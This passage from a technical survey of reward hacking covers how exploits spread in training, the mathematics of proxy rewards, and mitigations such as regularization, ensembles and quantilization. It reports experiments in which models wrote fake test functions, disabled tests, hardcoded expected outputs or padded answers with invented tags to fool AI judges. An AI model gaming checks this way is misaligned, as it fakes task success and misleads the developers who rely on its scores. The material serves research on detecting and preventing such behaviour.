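Training raises p if f is larger than h and lowers it if f is smaller. Suppose honest answers succeed half the time. If the grader accepts the exploit on 30 percent of prompts, training removes it everywhere, even where it would have worked. If the grader accepts it on 60 percent, training spreads it to every prompt, including the 40 percent where it fails. With separate parameters for each prompt, the model would learn the exploit on exactly the prompts where the grader accepts it.

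*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives a more general version, in which f gives more weight to prompts with stronger gradient connections and to prompts where the policy already tends to use the exploit. It also proves that a policy with separate parameters for each prompt can't respond during training to how many prompts accept an exploit.

### Experiments that measured the spread

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied spread between prompts using 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would check the solution, but did not include it. A model could write its own version that accepted wrong solutions, and the grader gave full marks to any solution that passed that version. The researchers recorded the onset of exploitation, defined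 as the first training step at which at least half of the answers used an exploit.

They then built a statistical model of how results on each problem change behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller language model and used it to predict the median onset for eight ways of training the larger one. The average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates based on five real runs of each way of training. However, they estimated the influences between problems from this fit and did not measure them by training on one problem and testing on another.

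Exploits that were common at the start did not always take over. In a second set of runs, many early answers passed the example tests because of ordinary mistakes and few memorized the expected outputs, but memorization eventually dominated. The answer that the fitted model ranked as most influential returned stored results for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

Onset also came early when training began with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions are rarer on the hard problems left for later, so they compete less with exploits. This corresponds to h falling below f in the simple model above. They used the fitted model to help design four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent relative to four standard orders.

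In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of cheating from one task to another. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and could edit both the puzzle file and the file that tested the solution. The models first learned from 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. They then trained by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3 percent of puzzles, almost always by disabling the test.

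The researchers then tested the models on programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, showing them up to three of the tests for each task. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after it for the Qwen model, and from 4 to 41 percent for a version specialized in coding. The models cheated in a new way, by copying expected outputs into their programs instead of disabling the tests, so they had learned more than one specific trick from the training.

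Part of this rise could come from a decline in honest solutions, because the measure leaves out solutions that failed the visible tests. But honest passes would have had to fall about twentyfold to explain the whole increase from 3 to 38 percent. The spread of cheating also varied between models. Of eight models trained without the o4-mini examples, only two learned to cheat on the puzzles, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated even when trained with them.

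Exploits can also spread between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to exploit code tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code exploits from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

A widespread exploit does more damage but is easier to notice. If a model uses it on 38 percent of tasks, a random sample of ten tasks has a 99 percent chance of including at least one case.

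### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of how training on a proxy can turn against the true reward. It applies to tasks with a finite number of states, such as positions on a grid, and a finite number of actions. For each state s and action a, let

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t).

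The sum runs over all steps t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. The list of these frequencies is a point η that represents the policy. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the policy's total expected reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, or η · R.

The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. With two states and two actions, it is a flat polygon. A reward is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more of it. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward after removing components perpendicular to the polytope, which affect all policies equally. The two rewards rank all policies identically only if θ is zero. For small steps in random directions, changes in the two rewards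 have a correlation of cos θ.

The proxy error is also linear in η, so policies with similar frequencies have similar errors. But an error that changes gradually can still cause harm if optimization moves the policy far enough from its starting point, as in the example of the essay that grew longer.

Suppose that a search starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it. If the face turns it away from the true reward by an angle ψ from the proxy's direction, the true reward changes in proportion to cos(θ + ψ) in a two-dimensional example. It therefore falls once θ + ψ exceeds 90°. With θ = 60° and both rewards scaled to length 1, a search might go through three stages:

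| Part of the path | Angle ψ | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| First face | 20° | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Second face | 45° | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires only an upper limit on θ. The search stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward).

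In the example, sin 60° is 0.87, so the search stops before the second face. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, as in steepest ascent, this rule selects the policy on the path with the best worst-case outcome over all true rewards within the angle θ. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the assumed limit.

The rule has to allow for the worst direction, so it can give up a lot of true reward. If the search had turned towards the true reward by the same angles at the two faces, continuing along the second face would have gained 0.97 per unit of distance.

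In 30,400 tests on small artificial tasks, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. That share depends on the mix of tasks and proxies. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task.

### Proxies that never reverse a comparison

Early stopping protects one search path, but Joar Skalse and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a proxy could be safe for every possible search. They called two rewards hackable if some policy scores higher than another on one reward but lower on the other. They proved that on any set of policies containing an open set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes every policy within some small distance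 of one of its members.

The likely reason is geometric. If u and v are rewards of length 1 separated by a nonzero angle θ, a step in the direction u − v raises the first by an amount proportional to 1 − cos θ and lowers the second by the same amount. In an open set, a small enough step in that direction is always possible.

Finite sets of policies allow exceptions because a proxy can give different policies the same score. Suppose three policies have true values of 0, 1 and 2. A proxy that scores them 0, 1 and 1 fails to distinguish the best two but never scores a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem about finite sets by adding a missing condition. Such a proxy exists for any true reward, provided the points representing the policies don't all lie on one line. If the three policies were evenly spaced along a line,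 every reward would change by the same amount from each policy to the next, so no reward could produce the scores 0, 1 and 1.

This exception is hard to rely on in a large search, since a proxy for 1,000 policies would have to avoid reversing the order of any of the 499,500 pairs. Neural networks can vary their behaviour continuously, but a network with few parameters can't produce every nearby policy, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it. The conclusion still holds if at least one available step raises one reward and lowers the other.

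*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to agents that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of their actions. Even with the correct reward, any two world models that rank policies differently will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the models values all policies equally. This remains true if the set of policies includes only nearly optimal ones or only nearly deterministic ones. The conditions that allow unhackable rewards on finite policy sets do not guarantee that world models can avoid such reversals.

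### The size and probability of harm

A reversed pair may be harmless. Suppose that both rewards have length 1, the angle between them is θ, and no two policies are more than a distance D apart. The policy that is best for the proxy then has a regret of at most

2 sin(θ/2) × D,

because the two rewards can't disagree by more than this about the difference between any two policies. At an angle of 1°, the regret is at most 0.017D, although the proxy is still hackable.

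For world models, the 2026 paper defines a graded version. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about which of two policies is better and each prefers its favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event at the next step, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. No disagreement of size ε is then possible if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

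((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends it only to 101 steps, because errors accumulate.

Neither bound gives the probability that training will find a harmful policy, which depends on the starting point, the training method and how common the exploits are. The original definition counts a proxy as hackable whether it has a single tiny reversal or a catastrophic exploit next to the starting policy.

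### Sudden changes in behaviour

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains that a small change in the reward can greatly change the optimal policy. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). But if two actions are tied or nearly tied, the optimal policy can jump from one to the other.

Suppose a grader gives honest programs a score of 0.80 and programs with memorized answers 0.79. If a small revision to the grader raises the score for memorized answers to 0.81, the highest-scoring policy switches from always writing honest programs to always using memorized answers. The highest possible score rises by only 0.01, but the true value may fall to zero.

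Xu proves that rewarding randomness (entropy) makes the policy change smoothly. If the policy in the example chooses each type of program with a probability proportional to e^(score/0.1), the revision raises the share of memorized answers only from 47.5 to 52.5 percent. The policy is more stable, but it was already using memorized answers almost half the time before the revision.

An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly as it becomes more capable, even if the reward function stays the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, the COVID-19 pandemic and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew.

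In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the other cars. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

One possible explanation, based on the polytope account, is that a more capable agent gets further along the path and passes the point where the true reward starts to fall. Pan and colleagues also found that giving an agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even for agents that exploited the proxy. But more capability was not always harmful. When the Atari proxy rewarded survival with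 as little shooting as possible, larger networks also tended to get higher game scores.

### A guarantee based on distance from the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the change in true reward for a policy that stays close enough to a known starting policy. Let T and P be the true and proxy rewards for a state and action, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. If their correlation is r, then

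P = r × T + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with T. A new policy visits states and actions with different frequencies, so the average of E can rise. The limit on that rise is √χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of

(new frequency)² / (old frequency)

over all states and actions, minus 1. The frequencies are the η values, scaled to add up to 1. It follows that

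gain in T ≥ (gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Suppose that r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, it may fall by as much as 1.25 standard deviations. The largest possible proxy gain for a given χ² is √χ² standard deviations. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if training achieves more than 60 percent of that maximum.

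Penalizing chi-squared divergence, or the closely related Rényi divergence, can limit heavy-tailed exploits that a KL penalty fails to prevent. For example, raising an exploit's frequency from one in 10,000 to one in ten produces a KL divergence of only 0.6 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

The bound uses the frequencies of states and actions, but the usual penalty for language models compares only the probabilities of actions. In a long task, small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy by the usual measure, but blood glucose went far outside the healthy range.

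Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings. The table shows the true reward, and higher numbers are better:

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
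| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |

The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt. In that setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. All the figures for penalties use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, so they somewhat overstate what a developer who can't measure true reward would achieve.

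### Policies that go further but exploit less

Distance from the starting policy limits how much the proxy error can change, but it doesn't determine how much it does change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, demonstrates this with three possible outputs. All are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. The starting policy chooses each output a third of the time, so its average score is already too high by 0.33. Each of two methods can either keep this policy or switch to one alternative:

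| Method | Probabilities under the alternative | KL divergence from the start | Largest average error available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

By this measure, method A can move about 20 times as far as method B, but it moves away from the output that the proxy overrates, while method B moves slightly towards it.

Wahi also gives a general limit. If the errors of individual outputs all lie within a range of width M, a policy with KL divergence d from the starting policy can change the average error by at most M × √(d/2). For method B, the limit is 0.08 and the actual change is 0.07. For method A, the limit is 0.37 and the average error falls by 0.18.

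If one method can produce every policy that another can, it is at least as exploitable, because the other's worst policy is among those it can produce. But a particular search might never find its method's worst policy. A more restricted method can also do great harm if the proxy has a large error close to the starting policy. In a calculation with five outputs, where the proxy overrated the most common one more than any other, Wahi found that a tightly restricted search reduced the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while the proxy rose to 0.87.

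The same problem can occur when developers revise a model's prompt instead of its parameters, because the same prompt affects the answers to every input. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt led a model to adopt an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge approved 80.0 percent of the model's explanations, up from 23.1 percent, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

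## Changing the proxy or the search to reduce the risk

People who rely on a flawed proxy can change its errors or limit the search. Smoothing makes the errors vary less between similar options, adversarial training targets the largest errors, and averaging several scorers shrinks the errors they don't share. Limiting the search leaves the proxy unchanged but weakens selection.

### Training towards flat regions

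Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model's parameters to raise the average score J. With gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues instead maximize

J − γ × ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the score.

A score that changes faster than true value can must be wrong somewhere, and at a flat maximum, pairs of similar outputs rarely differ much in score. Let L again be the fastest rate at which true value can change. Let P be the chance that two of the policy's outputs are within a distance δ of each other but differ in score by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's average loss when predicting preferences then exceeds that of a perfect proxy by at least

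2 × (s(K) − s(Lδ))² × P,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in score into a probability of being preferred. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.013. Random guessing has a total loss of 0.69, so this guarantees only a slight inaccuracy. The inequality also works in one direction only. Steep pairs prove that the proxy is wrong, but their absence doesn't prove that it is right.

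The proof assumes a continuous output with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, and a distance under which similar texts have similar true value. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on experiments with small Qwen 2.5 models:

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
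| School mathematics with an exact checker, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| School mathematics with an AI judge, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| School mathematics with an AI judge, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The model in the last row answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly before training. Training on the AI judge's scores without a penalty almost destroyed the model's accuracy. In a similar run with the smaller model, answers got undeserved high scores by including extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as this exploitation began. The method also adds little computing time. In one experiment, it lengthened each parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers for that update took 7.4 seconds.

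Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty could even cause exploitation where the proxy is flat but wrong, though they did not see this in their experiments. The essay grader that slightly overrates every added sentence has this kind of error, because its score never changes steeply.

### Smoothed protein landscapes

Protein designers have smoothed the proxy itself. They often have few measurements, and a model trained on them can contain many false peaks. Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, used such a model to score up to 250,000 sequences, including mutated versions of the measured ones. They linked each sequence to its nearest neighbours and replaced the scores y with the smoothed scores z that minimize

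Σ (y_i − z_i)² + γ × Σ (z_i − z_j)².

The first sum covers all sequences, and the second covers all linked pairs. They then trained a new model on the smoothed scores and searched that model instead.

With smoothing, one existing search method reached a fitness of 39 percent, up from 18 percent, on a benchmark based on a fluorescent protein. On a benchmark based on a virus used in gene therapy, the fitness it reached rose from 4 to 44 percent. Smoothing may have helped by removing false peaks, or by removing real but minor peaks where the search used to get stuck.

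The results are scores from another trained model, not laboratory measurements. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) still uses the published smoothed model and evaluator on these benchmarks, so errors in that evaluator could affect newer comparisons too.

The formula also shows what smoothing can't do. Suppose that one sequence scores 1, its ten neighbours score 0, and γ = 1. If the neighbours' scores stay close to 0, the peak's smoothed score is

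1 / (1 + 10γ) = 0.09.

Smoothing lowers a peak by the same amount whether the peak is an error or an exceptionally good protein. If the model overrates every sequence in a large region by 1, smoothing leaves that error almost unchanged except near the region's edge, because neighbours inside the region have the same error. Smoothing therefore improves the ranking only where the error changes more steeply between neighbouring sequences than the true value does.

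Later studies found related limits. *A Variational Perspective on Generative Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) reports that smoothing the model made the designs less varied with both of the search methods examined. In *Navigating heterogeneous protein landscapes through geometry-aware smoothing* (2026), the performance score of a different smoothing method fell from 0.92 to 0.87 when the researchers slightly widened the range of smoothing.

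### Training a reward model on its own exploits

Adversarial training is meant to reduce a reward model's largest errors directly. Developers search for bad answers that the model scores highly and add them to the training data as answers to reject. After retraining, they can repeat the search on the new model.

How much this helps depends on whether correcting one exploit also fixes others. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 exploits and the search finds an exploit 1,000 times, with every exploit equally likely each time. If correcting an exploit fixes only that one, about 37 percent remain. If the exploits form 100 groups of ten and correcting one fixes its whole group, almost none remain. Correlated errors are therefore easier to repair, for the same reason that they are easier to audit.

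Retraining can also create new errors, and it can't correct exploits that the search never reaches. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that listing every exploit is infeasible, but collecting examples of good answers is fairly easy. Broad errors can survive adversarial training too. For example, the robust classifiers sometimes used the background to tell horses from zebras.

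### Averaging several scorers

Averaging the scores of several reward models or AI judges reduces the error wherever the scorers make different mistakes. Let η be the correlation between two scorers' errors on the same option. This is a different quantity from ρ, the correlation between one scorer's errors on two options. If each of m scorers has error variance σ², their average has error variance

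(m × σ² + m(m − 1) × ησ²) / m² = σ² × (1 + η(m − 1)) / m.

Averaging therefore divides the error variance by

m / (1 + η(m − 1)).

This is Kish's formula with scorers in place of options. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives the same factor for models that jointly choose between two answers. Averaging ten scorers with independent errors divides the error variance by 10. If the errors have correlation η = 0.5, the variance is divided by only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and adding more scorers can't raise that factor above 1/η = 2.

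| Scorers | η | Error variance | Optimism | True value of winner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 3.09 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.43 | 2.60 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.33 | 2.64 | 0.60 |

These figures are for a search over 1,000 independent options with Gaussian errors and Var V = 1. Going from ten correlated scorers to 100 barely helps.

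AI judges can be nearly this correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulations, independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated voting rules closed at most 11 percent of this gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

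In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether averaging reward models prevents exploitation. They compared ensembles of five reward models that all started from the same pretrained language model with ensembles of five that each started from a separately pretrained one. They used a larger reward model to measure how often summaries selected by best-of-n beat ordinary ones. The win rate was 85.3 percent with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with shared pretraining and 90 percent with separate pretraining.

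Reinforcement learning still exploited the errors that all five reward models shared. In the chat task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and made them copy much more from the original text, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter, with numbers left out. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to outputs unlike the training data, and that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way on those outputs.

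Disagreement among scorers can warn of some errors, but not of an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every scorer gives an answer 8 points, its true value may be 8 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence about the answer's quality can distinguish them.

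Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics questions. Averaging all five scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. No other method clearly beat averaging. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the questions, so the experiment may have missed modest differences.

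### Quantilization

Changing the search can also reduce the risk, even if the proxy stays the same. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, which starts from a base distribution of options considered reasonably safe, such as the actions people ordinarily take. A quantilizer ranks these options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the method with the example of a system that maximizes stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash.

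Let p(x) be the probability of option x under the base distribution, and let c(x) be its hidden cost, which can't be negative. The quantilizer picks each option in the top fraction with probability p(x)/q and never picks the others. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ over the top fraction of c(x) × p(x)/q ≤ (1/q) × Σ over all options of c(x) × p(x).

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound holds however heavy the tail of the costs is and however the errors correlate. Clusters of exploits don't change the bound, because an expected cost depends only on each option's own probability and cost.

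A similar bound holds when someone draws n options and picks at random from the k that score highest. Each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, however bad it is, so the expected harm is at most n/k times that of a single draw from the base distribution. Best-of-n is the case k = 1, so capping it at 100 draws gives the same guarantee as picking at random from the top ten of 1,000.

| Search | Average score | Average true value | Chance of picking an exploit | Limit on expected cost, relative to the base |
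|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1,000 times |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 | 2.65 | 1.87 | 1.0% | 100 times |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 100 times |
| Random pick from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 10 times |

Scores are in standard deviations. The first two columns of results assume Gaussian values and errors with equal variances and leave out exploits. The exploit column assumes that one draw in 10,000 is an exploit and that exploits outscore everything else. For the same guarantee, quantilization yields slightly better options than a cap on draws, but it requires scoring ten or a hundred times as many options.

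The guarantee is useful only if exploits are rare in the base distribution. If 1 percent of ordinary options are exploits, a limit of 100 times that rate is 100 percent, which rules nothing out. The guarantee also weakens when a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Each step can make a choice up to 1/q times as likely, so with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of five choices can become 100,000 times as likely. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

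Correlation still affects how the harm is distributed. If people use the 1 percent quantilizer in the second row 1,000 times, they should expect about ten exploits. These could be separate incidents, but if all the uses depend on the same random choice, there is instead a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail at once.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty limits how far a whole policy moves. Pessimistic best-of-n instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unusual. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network usually predicts less accurately for unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the network's error from each answer's score before picking the highest-scoring answer.

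They drew up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model. The second column shows the reward model's accuracy at its best number of draws, which is what a cap chosen with hindsight would achieve:

| Benchmark | Reward model, best cap | Reward model, 512 draws | Reward model and penalty, 512 draws | Penalty alone, 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
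| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty worked better than any cap on the reward model alone. On the other two benchmarks, the combined score did worse than the best cap, but better than the reward model alone at 512 draws. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best on those two benchmarks, which suggests that the reward model's scores did more harm than good. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. A developer would have to estimate the best cap in advance, for example from the turnover point n*.

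Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty demoted a wrong answer that also lacked the required final line. A more accurate prediction network worked less well, perhaps because it could predict unusual answers too. The method does not protect against exploits that look ordinary, and it can reject a good answer for being original.

### What an audit can measure in advance

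An auditor can estimate ρ, the correlation between options, by measuring the true value of two answers to each of several hundred prompts. Subtracting each answer's true value from its score gives two errors per prompt, and the correlation between these errors across prompts is an estimate of ρ. With 200 prompts and a true ρ of 0.5, the estimate will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. For 1,000 equally correlated Gaussian errors, the expected largest error would then be between 2.05 and 2.51 standard deviations, which is precise enough for planning an ordinary search.

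The auditor should also check how well the proxy ranks answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. The judge gave tied scores in 67 percent of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent.

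Errors in measuring the true values distort both the correlation between scorers and the correlation between options. Suppose that two scorers' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and that the auditor's measurements have independent errors that also have a variance of 1. Each measurement error affects both scorers' apparent errors equally, so their correlation appears to be (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. If each option has its own measurement error, the correlation between options appears lower than it is, so a true ρ of 0.6 would appear to be 0.3. Afrin and Shihab show that measuring each answer twice, independently, can remove the distortion between scorers. The auditor calculates one scorer's errors from the first measurement and the other's from the second, so the scorers' apparent errors no longer share a measurement error.

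Estimates of rare, large errors are much less reliable. If 300 randomly chosen answers include no exploits, the exploit rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a search over 1,000 draws would almost certainly include an exploit. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without an exploit.

Afrin and Shihab ran into this problem when they tried to certify a limit on the error a search could select. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for uncertainty was about 0.61. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

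An ensemble could have more exploits that fool every scorer than the pairwise correlations between its scorers suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar discrepancy among 67 language models given the same mathematics problems. A Gaussian model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3 percent of problems, but they all failed on 5.2 percent. The observed rate is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that sets of models with identical pairwise correlations can have different rates of joint failure.

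Auditing the highest-scoring answers finds exploits more efficiently than auditing random ones. An auditor could score 30,000 answers automatically and check only the top 300. If every exploit scores in the top 1 percent, this finds as many exploits as checking all 30,000. The result applies only to answers the model ordinarily produces, so the auditor has to repeat the check after further training. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers would almost never have appeared in such a sample.
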